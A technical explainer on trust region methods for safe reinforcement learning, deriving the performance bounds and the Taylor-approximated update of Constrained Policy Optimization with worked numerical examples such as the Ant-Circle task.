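# Trust region methods for safe reinforcement learning: Taylor approximations and variational inference

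## Safe reinforcement learning as a constrained problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or wear on a machine, within a limit. Researchers usually express this as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, and then search for the behaviour that earns the most reward while staying within the limit. Trust region methods search in small steps, so that data from the agent's old behaviour still predicts the results of its new behaviour reasonably well.

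### A robot on a circle

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a task called Circle that contains all the parts of the problem. In the Ant-Circle version, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, earns reward for running fast around a circle of radius 10. At every time step, the simulator assigns a cost of 1 if the ant is more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre line, and 0 otherwise. This safe strip has no walls, so the ant encounters its boundary only through the cost. About four fifths of the circle lies outside the strip, so the behaviour that earns the most reward also accumulates cost. The best permitted path replaces the arcs outside the strip with straight runs along its edges.

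The state s is what the agent observes at one time step, here a list of 32 numbers. The action a is the agent's output, here 8 numbers that drive the joints. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For the policy, Achiam and colleagues used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the network's adjustable parameters.

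A run produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, the value used in these experiments, a reward 138 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected discounted cost, defined in the same way. An ant that spent all 500 steps of a run outside the strip would have a discounted cost of about 184, while the limit is 10.

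The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent keeps to its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage function measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Cost has its own value and advantage functions. Suppose the ant is near the edge of the strip and its expected future cost there is 6. If turning outward raises that figure to 8, the action has a cost advantage of +2, and if turning inward lowers it to 5, the cost advantage is −1. Bista (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a positive reward advantage is a reason to make an action more likely, while a positive cost advantage is a reason to make it less likely.

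These expectations aren't known exactly, so safe methods usually train two critics, networks that learn to predict them from experience, one for reward and one for cost. Errors in the cost estimates can lead directly to harm. In the ant and humanoid tasks, Achiam and colleagues had to apply an extra discount to later time steps when they estimated cost advantages. Without this discount, they greatly overestimated how steeply cost changes with the policy, and the algorithm took unsafe steps.

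### Reward and cost kept apart

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a starting distribution and a reward function. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit d. The task is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the feasible set is the set of all such policies. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the methods work.

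An exercise in Bista's textbook shows the difference a cost limit makes. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy because its return is higher, but in the CMDP only the second is allowed. The limit applies to the average cost over many runs, which is a weak notion of safety because the average can be low even if a rare run is disastrous.

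Small CMDPs can be solved exactly. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes the classical method, in which the unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the agent visits each state and picks each action there. Reward and cost are both linear in those frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program. This method requires a manageable number of states and known transition probabilities, and the ant task has neither.

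### Why a fixed penalty falls short

The simplest alternative to a constraint is to multiply the cost by a fixed coefficient, subtract the result from the reward, and train as usual. Achiam and colleagues tried this on Ant-Circle with coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. Their cost in this test was slightly stricter than a count of steps outside the strip, because it also included a learned estimate of the chance of leaving the strip within the next 20 steps. With a coefficient of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred massive costs. With 5, it kept cost low but never learned to earn any reward. A coefficient between 1 and 5 might work, but finding it would require a full training run for each value tried.

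Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a coefficient is difficult to choose because it sets a rate of exchange between reward and cost, while the requirement specifies a level of cost. The designer cannot tell from the problem which rate will produce which level. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search needed seven training runs to find a suitable coefficient.

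Sometimes no penalty coefficient recovers the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. Suppose the constraint is replaced with a penalty of c times sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is violated. For every c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which is safer than required and has the worst possible objective value. They still consider a penalty appropriate when a quantity is a preference to trade off against others.

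*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that CMDPs can have the same jump, using an example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at location 1 and at least a third at location 2, and otherwise as much time as possible at location 0. From location 0 it must move to 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to 0. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward of 1 per step at location 0 and a fixed weight per step at each of the others. If both weights are below 1, the best policy visits location 0 every second step, which leaves too little time for the other two. If location 1 has the larger weight and that weight is above 1, the best policy stays there permanently. If both weights equal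 1, every policy receives the same reward, so maximizing the reward does not single out the coin toss.

This happens even though CMDPs have no duality gap, as Santiago Paternain and co-authors proved in earlier work. With the right weights, the best value of the weighted problem equals the best value of the constrained one, but knowing those weights is not always enough to find the right policy.

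### A price on cost, and why it lags

A natural next step is to let the coefficient change during training. The Lagrangian combines the two objectives:

L(π, ν) = J_R(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d)

Here the nonnegative number ν (nu) is the Lagrange multiplier, or cost multiplier, which sets how much weight cost has relative to reward. For a single action the combined advantage is A_R − νA_C, so an action with a reward advantage A_R of 3 and a cost advantage A_C of 0.8 is worth encouraging when ν is 2 (3 − 1.6 = 1.4) and worth discouraging when ν is 4 (3 − 3.2 = −0.2).

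A primal-dual method alternates between two moves. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it adjusts the price:

ν := max(0, ν + α (J_C(π) − d))

The learning rate α (alpha) scales each adjustment to ν. With a limit of 10 and α = 0.01, an expected cost of 60 raises ν by 0.5. Cost in the circle task cannot go below zero, so ν can fall by at most 0.1 per update and takes a long time to come down if it has risen too far.

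A deeper problem is that ν responds late to violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that, ignoring the floor at zero, ν after many updates equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past violations, with safe iterations counting as negative. When cost first exceeds the limit, this sum is still small and the penalty is weak. ν keeps growing as long as cost stays above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The large penalty then pushes cost well below the limit, and reward suffers. The penalty comes down only after a stretch of excessive caution, and by then the policy is free to drift above the limit again.

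Controllers that react only to accumulated error, a scheme called integral control, can oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the Lagrange multiplier update is a form of integral control. In one of their tasks, with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

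For example, Achiam and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on Ant-Circle with the multiplier ν starting at 0. Cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The ν needed to keep it inside the strip then rose faster than the update could follow, and cost spiked. Starting with a very high ν does not solve the problem. In simpler tasks with a point mass instead of the ant, an initial ν of 1000 kept cost within the limit but could cut reward substantially, and they argue that on harder tasks ν may already have fallen by the time the agent discovers a dangerous skill. They were promoting a rival method, but they gave the primal-dual baseline the same trust region updates and reported the better of two learning rates, so the comparison looks fair.

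The policy can also lag behind the multiplier. In the three-location problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the multiplier for location 1 crossed its threshold after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only at around 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. The swings also don't die out in this problem. The agent meets its requirements on average over time, but the policy it has when training stops may be far from a solution.

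Stooke and colleagues damped the oscillation by adding terms for the current violation and its rate of change. Zhang and colleagues find that this method depends heavily on well-tuned settings, and they add a running estimate of outside disturbances. Work on the lag continued with *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit.

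### Measuring a change of policy

A different approach is to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. That requires a measure of how far the new policy is from the old one, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

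Suppose the ant could only turn inward or outward, and the current policy picks each with probability 0.5. A new policy that turns inward with probability 0.6 has a divergence of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02, from the current one. If that probability is 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37. Divergence depends on the order of the policies, and measuring from the current policy to the 0.9 policy gives about 0.51. Achiam and colleagues allowed an average divergence of 0.01 per update, which in this example would let the probabilities move from 0.5 each to about 0.57 and 0.43.

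An on-policy method learns only from runs of the current policy and discards them after each update. In Ant-Circle, each iteration used 100,000 time steps, so the ant had taken about 35 million steps by the time it learned to run. An off-policy method also reuses stored data from earlier policies. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), off-policy methods need fewer samples but suffer from biased value estimates, while on-policy methods give steadier updates but need more data. On a physical robot, the number of samples also affects safety, because each extra step could cause damage.

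Even an on-policy method needs an off-policy estimate at each update, because it must predict the proposed policy's cost using only data from the current policy. This estimate becomes less reliable as the two policies differ more.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

"Safe" can describe only the final policy or every policy during training. The final policy may be all that matters for an agent that learns in a simulator before it controls a real machine. An agent that learns on the machine itself needs every policy to be safe, which Stooke and colleagues state as J_C(π_k) ≤ d at every iteration k.

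Milosevic and colleagues measure the shortfall with cost regret, which adds up the amounts by which policies exceed the cost limit during training, without subtracting anything for policies that stay below it. A primal-dual method whose cost swings around the limit therefore scores badly, even if its average cost meets the limit exactly. Belouadah and colleagues count how often training exceeds the limit and how long each recovery takes, but their count of violations leaves out the first 30 per cent of training, when the agent may be most dangerous.

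Final scores can hide violations of the cost limit during training. On a humanoid task in the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), all the constrained methods met the limit at the end of training, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it earlier. FOCOPS, a method from 2020, computes the best action probabilities before updating the network.

Two families of methods are designed to control cost at each update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed, and its successors replace the constrained update with a Taylor approximation that is linear in reward and cost and quadratic in KL divergence, then solve it for the network's parameters. FOCOPS and the later variational method CVPO first solve for the action probabilities, then fit the network to them.

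## Why small policy changes keep cost predictable

An exact formula links the costs of any two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for returns, and the same proof works for cost. If π is the current policy and π′ is a proposed one, then

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s ~ ρ_π′ and a ~ π′

E means the expected value, ~ means "drawn from", and A_C is the cost advantage under the current policy. The distribution ρ_π′ (rho) gives the share of time that the new policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ = 0.995, converts an average per step into a discounted total. This formula is called the performance difference identity.

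On average, the cost advantage of an action equals the immediate cost, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. The proof adds up these terms, with discounting, along a run of the new policy. Every value except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving the discounted cost of the run minus V(s₀), the current policy's expected cost from the same starting state.

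Estimating ρ_π′ is difficult because data from the current policy do not show which states the new policy will visit. Running the new policy to find out could cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Old states, new actions

The remedy is to keep the new policy's actions but use the current policy's states:

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s ~ ρ_π and a ~ π′

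L_C is the surrogate for cost, and L_R is the same expression for reward. Both can be estimated using only data from the current policy, because reweighting corrects for the change in action probabilities. If the current policy turns inward with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6, each recorded inward turn counts 1.2 times and each outward turn 0.8 times.

At π′ = π, the surrogate and the true cost have the same value and the same gradient with respect to θ, because the current policy's average advantage is zero in every state. Changing the policy slightly moves this average slightly away from zero and slightly changes which states the policy visits. The surrogate includes the change in average advantage and omits only the product of the two changes, which is much smaller than either.

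A circle task reduced to two states, inside and outside the strip, illustrates the surrogate's error. The agent starts inside, drifts out with probability p at each step, and always returns one step later. Each step outside costs 1, and γ is 0.995. With p = 0.05, the expected discounted cost is 9.48, just under a limit of 10. For a new policy with p = 0.06, the surrogate predicts 11.28 and the true cost is 11.27. For p = 0.10, it predicts 18.51 and the true cost is 18.10. The second change is five times as large as the first, but its error is about 24 times as large, so the error grows roughly with the square of the change.

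*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that, because the gradients match, a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true objective, but that the gradients don't determine how small the step must be.

### From a shift in states to a bound on cost

Achiam and colleagues bounded the surrogate's error for CPO. Let ε_C be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. If the advantages are known exactly, the surrogate is wrong only because it weights the states incorrectly, so its error is at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the absolute change in those weights, summed over all states.

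The next step limits the shift itself. The total variation between two policies in a state, TV(s), is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.1. Achiam and colleagues proved that

Σ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[TV(s)], with s ~ ρ_π

When the policies differ by TV(s) in a state, at most that share of visits to the state leads somewhere new. The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts probability both where it leaves and where it arrives. After a departure, the two paths may have nothing in common, so the proof lets the difference last for the whole discounted future, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) steps. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, whereas the ant's are continuous. Together the two steps give

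J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)], with s ~ ρ_π

Trust region methods limit KL divergence instead of total variation. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that total variation is at most √(KL/2). It holds for any two distributions in either order, so it applies even though CPO measures divergence from the new policy to the current one and Schulman and colleagues measure it from the current policy to the new one. Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the square root, so if the average KL divergence is at most δ (delta), the average total variation is at most √(δ/2).

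The last step uses the update rule. CPO picks a new policy from the trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ, and requires its surrogate cost to be within the limit d. If the algorithm solves this problem exactly,

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Similarly, the return can fall by at most √(2δ) γε_R/(1 − γ)² in one update, where ε_R is the same quantity for reward. The argument for this bound relies on the current policy being one of the candidates, so that at least one candidate has a surrogate return no worse than the current return. In CPO, the current policy is a candidate only if it is feasible. CVPO has its own version of the cost bound for the stage that fits the policy network.

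### From the worst state to the average state

Earlier bounds had the same structure but measured the change in policy differently. In Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, the agent follows a new candidate policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. As Schulman and colleagues state the bound, the return of this mixture is at least its surrogate minus 2γεα²/(1 − γ)². The bound applies only to such mixtures, which are unwieldy in practice.

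Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of stochastic policies as the basis for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method on which CPO builds. Their α is the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most. The amount subtracted from the surrogate becomes 4γεα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. In their proof, both policies use the same random numbers, so at each step they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first disagreement, so an error requires at least two, which is why α is squared.

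A sampled run covers only some states, so it may not include the worst state, where the old and new policies differ most. In a large problem, the agent may also hardly ever visit that state. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) replaced the worst-state divergence with an average over the states that the current policy visits. It covered only the lower bound on return, and the CPO paper added the upper bound needed for a cost limit.

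The gain can be large. Suppose two policies have a total variation of 0.5 in states that make up 1 per cent of visits, and are identical elsewhere. The average total variation is then 0.005, and the resulting error term is at least 100 times smaller than TRPO's. But the improvement is incomplete because ε_C is still a maximum over all states. Achiam calls estimating ε the one remaining challenge, and suggests either a worst-case value, which may make the steps too cautious, or a heuristic one, which may let performance drop.

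The worst-state version is still in use. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the basis of trust region methods in work on training language models.<br>

### What 5,629 means

With the settings that Achiam and colleagues used, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, √(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)² is about 5,629, so the guarantee becomes

J_C(π′) ≤ d + 5,629 ε_C

The limit d was 5 for the point mass on the circle and 10 for the ant and the humanoid. In two other tasks, where the agent collects apples and avoids bombs, d was 0.1 or 0.2. The highest possible discounted cost in Ant-Circle is about 184, so the bound permits every policy once ε_C exceeds roughly 0.031.

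A small policy change is enough to reach that value. In the state near the edge of the strip, turning outward has a cost advantage of +2 and turning inward has one of −1. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the inward turn to the outward turn raises the average cost advantage there by 0.03, and 5,629 × 0.03 is about 169.

ε_C depends on how much the policy changes. The current policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so a policy close to it has an average close to zero. Schulman and colleagues prove that the average in a state is at most twice the total variation times the largest advantage. Halving every change in action probability halves both ε_C and the average total variation, so the error bound falls to a quarter.

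In the two-state example, the surrogate constraint allows p to rise from 0.05 to about 0.0529. At that point ε_C is only 0.0027, which makes the allowance 15.4 and the guaranteed ceiling 25.4. The true cost is 9.999, so the bound holds, but the surrogate is far more accurate than the bound guarantees.

Limiting the average divergence does not by itself keep ε_C small. A state that accounts for 1 per cent of visits can have a KL divergence of 1 while the average is still 0.01. ε_C also cannot be calculated directly from the data, because it depends on the new policy and on states that the runs may never have reached.

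Errors in the critics loosen the bound further. Achiam showed that for returns, an error of up to c in the estimated advantages can add as much as 2c/(1 − γ) times the average total variation, and the same argument applies to cost. With c = 0.1 and an average total variation of about 0.07, the largest that δ = 0.01 permits, this can add as much as 2.8 to a cost whose limit is 10. The estimate of the current policy's cost also has sampling error, and CPO solves each update only approximately.

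The bound therefore justifies constraining the surrogate cost and limiting the average KL divergence so that the surrogate stays accurate. It does not show that a particular training run stayed within its cost limit. In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues describe their guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which is consistent with the bound. Elsewhere they write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, which the bound for the trust region update does not support.

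### Discount factors close to 1

The multiplier of ε_C is as large as 5,629 mostly because of the discount factor. With δ = 0.01, it is about 13 for γ = 0.9, 1,400 for γ = 0.99 and 141,000 for γ = 0.999. Shrinking the trust region can compensate, but δ has to fall a long way because the multiplier is proportional to its square root. Reducing the multiplier from 5,629 to 1 at γ = 0.995 would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

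*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the TRPO and CPO lower bounds on improvement go to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, even after the discounted return is multiplied by 1 − γ to turn it into an average per step. In practice, TRPO tends to work best with γ close to 1, as *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out, and the bounds are least informative there.

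The two-state example suggests why the general bound is so loose. When p rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the weights of the two states shift by a total of 0.018. The general bound on that shift is 3.8, even though two distributions can differ by at most 2. The bound covers cases where one different action changes the next 200 steps, but this agent is back inside the strip one step after leaving it. A robot that falls over and cannot get up would be closer to the worst case.

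Tighter bounds are possible. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* gives bounds that stay finite as γ approaches 1 and become bounds on average reward, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives an average-case bound for constrained problems. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the trust region as a design guide and tunes δ rather than deriving it from the theory. It proves that when language models learn from complete episodes, where γ is effectively 1, TRPO's theoretical trust region contains only the old policy.

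### Why the power of 1 − γ varies between papers

Some papers multiply returns and costs by 1 − γ, which changes how the bound looks but doesn't make it tighter. The limit shrinks by the same factor, so a limit of 10 becomes 0.05 when γ = 0.995. If the advantages stay unscaled, the allowance becomes √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ), or about 28 ε_C. The ratio of the allowance to the limit is the same as before, when the allowance was 5,629 ε_C and the limit was 10.

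If the advantages are scaled too, ε_C shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ and the denominator returns to (1 − γ)². Milosevic and colleagues give the bound with 1 − γ in the denominator, but their definitions scale both the values and the advantages. Taken literally, their formula understates the allowance by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 200 at γ = 0.995. This looks like a notation error and doesn't affect how their algorithm works, but comparing guarantees across papers requires checking the definitions first.

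### Penalty or trust region

The bounds lead to two kinds of update. The penalty form builds the possible error into the problem:

maximise L_R(π′) − B_R √KL subject to L_C(π′) + B_C √KL ≤ d

Here KL is the average divergence between the policies, and each coefficient B is √2 γε/(1 − γ)² with the matching ε. The penalised return is a lower bound on the true return, and the penalised cost is an upper bound on the true cost. Both bounds are exact at π′ = π, where the divergence is zero. If the current policy meets the cost limit, it is therefore an allowed choice, and the best allowed choice also meets the limit and has at least as high a return. With exact estimates and an exact solution at each step, every later policy is also safe.

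The drawback is that the steps are very short. An algorithm that fixes ε_C in advance has to use a value large enough for any policy it might choose. In the two-state example, the largest cost advantage is 0.90. With ε_C set to that value and the penalty on total variation instead of KL divergence, p can rise only from 0.05 to about 0.0500076 in one update. Without a penalty, the surrogate constraint allows a step nearly 400 times longer, and the true cost still meets the limit.

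The trust region form, which CPO uses, removes both penalties and limits the divergence directly:

maximise L_R(π′) subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d and KL ≤ δ

The designer chooses δ, and the true cost may now exceed d by the allowance in the bound.

Schulman and colleagues made the same trade in TRPO, after finding that a smaller penalty coefficient was hard to choose reliably. They compared TRPO on simulated robots with the natural policy gradient, a similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient. For the natural gradient, they tried step sizes that differed by factors of three and kept the best. The natural gradient did well on the two easier problems, swimming and balancing a pole on a cart, but never learned to hop or walk forward. TRPO learned all four tasks with the same setting, δ = 0.01.

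Their evidence for averaging the divergence over states is weaker. They could run the worst-state version only on the cart and pole, with a linear policy of six parameters, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average version. A policy that small has little room to change sharply in one rare state while staying the same elsewhere, but a neural network has far more. Even with the average, solving the trust region problem exactly takes too much computation for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO solves its Taylor approximation instead.

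## Constrained Policy Optimization: linear cost, quadratic distance

In CPO's trust region problem, the surrogate return, the surrogate cost and the average KL divergence are complicated functions of the network's parameters θ. Even the small network that Achiam and colleagues trained on Ant-Circle has about 4,500 parameters. To get a problem with an exact solution, CPO replaces each function with a Taylor approximation, a simpler function that matches it near the current θ.

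### The Taylor approximation

Let x be the change in the parameters, θ′ − θ. A first-order expansion keeps only the value and the slope at the current policy:

L_R ≈ J_R(π) + gᵀx

L_C ≈ J_C(π) + bᵀx

Each entry of the gradient g is the rate at which the surrogate return changes with one parameter, and b is the corresponding gradient for the surrogate cost. The product gᵀx is the sum of the entries of g, each multiplied by the matching entry of x.

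*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers often call the surrogates themselves first-order approximations, although they need not be linear. The surrogates already leave out the change in the states that the policy visits. The Taylor step makes them linear in θ, which adds a second source of error by leaving out any curvature in the surrogates.

A first-order expansion of the KL divergence would be useless. The divergence is zero at x = 0 and never negative, so x = 0 is a minimum, and the slope there is zero too. The first term that does not vanish is quadratic:

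KL ≈ ½ xᵀHx

H is the Fisher matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence at the current policy. It measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. Changing a weight by 0.01 may hardly affect behaviour or may alter it greatly, depending on the weight.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter x and turns inward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.5 at x = 0. H is 0.25 at that point, so the approximate divergence is x²/8. Raising the probability to 0.6 requires x = 0.405, where the approximate divergence is 0.021 and the exact divergence is 0.020. At a probability of 0.9, the approximate divergence is 0.60 and the exact divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two policies in the divergence does not change its quadratic term, so CPO and TRPO use the same H even though they define the trust region with the policies in opposite orders.

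Let c = J_C(π) − d be the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. It is negative when there is room to spare. The update becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describe this problem as having a linear objective with linear and quadratic constraints. With two parameters, the trust region is an ellipse centred on the current policy, and the cost limit is a straight line that may cut off part of the ellipse. The solution is the point in the remaining part that lies furthest in the direction of g. TRPO solves the same problem without the cost limit. A more recent paper, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds a term for extreme costs to the constraint and then makes the same expansions.

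### Two multipliers in place of thousands of unknowns

The problem has as many unknowns as the network has parameters, but duality reduces them to two nonnegative numbers. One is the cost multiplier ν. The other, η (eta), is the multiplier of the KL limit. The Lagrangian is

gᵀx − ν(c + bᵀx) − η(½ xᵀHx − δ)

For given multipliers, the best x is the point where the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

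x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/η

The bracket weighs reward against cost in the same way as the combined advantage A_R − νA_C. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives the direction that most improves this combination for a given KL divergence, and η sets the step length. Schulman and colleagues point out that limiting the Euclidean distance between parameters, instead of the KL divergence, would give the standard policy gradient.

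Substituting x back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of ν and η alone:

(q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2η) − νc + ηδ

where q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. The correct multipliers minimise this function. Achiam and colleagues assume that H is positive definite, which makes the problem convex. If at least one step satisfies both constraints with room to spare, the minimum of this dual function equals the maximum of the original problem. With several costs, each has its own multiplier, so a problem with m costs has m + 1 unknowns however large the network is.

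With one cost, no numerical search is necessary. If the cost limit affects the solution,

η = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + ηc)/s

If it does not, ν is 0 and η is √(q/(2δ)), which gives the TRPO step.

### An example with two parameters

Let H be the identity matrix, so distance in the trust region is Euclidean. Let g = (3, 4), b = (0, 1), c = −0.1 and δ = 0.02. The trust region is a disc of radius √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. Only the second parameter affects cost, and cost can rise by 0.1 before it reaches the limit.

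Without the cost limit, the best step is 0.2 long and points along g. This step, (0.12, 0.16), has a predicted reward gain of 1.00, but it raises cost by 0.16 and breaks the limit. CPO raises the second parameter by only 0.10 and uses the rest of the trust region to raise the first by √(0.04 − 0.01) = 0.173. The step (0.173, 0.10) has a predicted gain of 0.92, which is 8 per cent less than without the limit.

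The formulas give the same answer. Here q = 25, r = 4 and s = 1, so η = √(9/0.03) = 17.3 and ν = 4 − 1.73 = 2.27. The multiplier ν is also the rate at which the gain in reward increases as the limit is raised, so raising the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.02 to the gain.

The primal-dual baseline in the same paper also moves along H⁻¹(g − νb) and scales the step to fill the same trust region. It differs only in using a stored ν. If that ν were 2.27, the baseline would take exactly CPO's step. If it were 0, the baseline would take (0.12, 0.16) and exceed the cost limit. If it were 4, the baseline would take (0.20, 0), gaining only 0.60 and using none of the cost increase the limit allows. CPO recalculates ν at every update, so it avoids the lag that makes primal-dual methods oscillate.

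### Whether the limit is within reach

The form of the solution depends on where the boundary c + bᵀx = 0 lies. The boundary point nearest the current policy is x = −cH⁻¹b/s, where xᵀHx equals c²/s. If c²/s exceeds 2δ, the boundary lies entirely outside the trust region. In the example, this happens when c is below −0.2 or above 0.2.

When c is below −0.2, every policy in the trust region meets the approximate limit, so the limit does not affect the CPO step. Between −0.2 and −0.16, some policies in the trust region violate the approximate limit, but the TRPO step still meets it. Above −0.16, the limit restricts the step.

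A policy that is slightly over the limit can return to it and still improve its reward. With c = +0.1, the solution is (0.173, −0.10), with ν = 5.73. This step removes the whole excess and increases the reward by 0.12.

With c = +0.3, no feasible step exists, because the largest reduction in cost within the trust region is 0.2. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers cost as far as the trust region permits:

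x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

In the example, this update is (0, −0.2). Predicted cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1 above the limit, and predicted reward falls by 0.8. If the gradients stayed the same, the next update could reach the limit.

Achiam and colleagues justify this direction by noting that the ordinary solution approaches it as the feasible part of the trust region shrinks to nothing. With c = 0.19, for instance, the step is (0.062, −0.19) and ν has risen to 13.1, so the direction does not change suddenly when the method switches to recovery. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses a different rule for tasks where any cost is unacceptable. It requires only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, which leaves some freedom to improve reward.

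### A missing factor of one half

The appendix of the CPO paper solves the problem with the limit xᵀHx ≤ δ instead of ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ. The dual in the main text has the same error, so its last term is half as large as it should be. The recovery formula correctly uses 2δ.

In the example, the appendix formula gives η = 30, ν = 1 and a step of (0.10, 0.10), which gains 0.70 instead of 0.92. The divergence is 0.01, half the allowed limit. The formula would also trigger recovery once c exceeded 0.141, although feasible steps exist up to c = 0.2. Replacing δ with 2δ in the formula corrects both problems.

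The slip also appears in later texts. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reprints the appendix formula. The documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, repeats the dual from the main text.

### From the formula to a neural network

For the ant's policy, H has about 20 million entries. For the 33,500-parameter policies that Schulman and colleagues trained to play Atari games, H would have over a billion. Inverting matrices of this size at every update is impractical.

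The conjugate gradient method solves Hy = g without storing or inverting H. It improves a guess for y step by step, and each step requires only the product of H with a vector, which software can compute by differentiating the KL divergence twice. CPO solves one system for H⁻¹g and another for H⁻¹b, then computes q, r and s as dot products.

Schulman and colleagues reported that conjugate gradients and a line search together require only slightly more computation than the gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a less favourable account, in which every conjugate gradient iteration needs another product with H, the line search adds policy evaluations, and the total computation grows with the size of the network and the data batch. CPO also requires solving a second system. Bista considers CPO more mathematically structured than a simple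 primal-dual method but harder to implement.

The line search checks for errors in the Taylor approximation by evaluating the actual surrogates and KL divergence at the proposed policy, using the data already collected. If the proposal fails these tests, the algorithm shortens the step by a constant factor and tests again. This catches a surrogate that rises faster than its linear approximation. It cannot detect errors caused by the new policy visiting different states, because the data come from the old policy.

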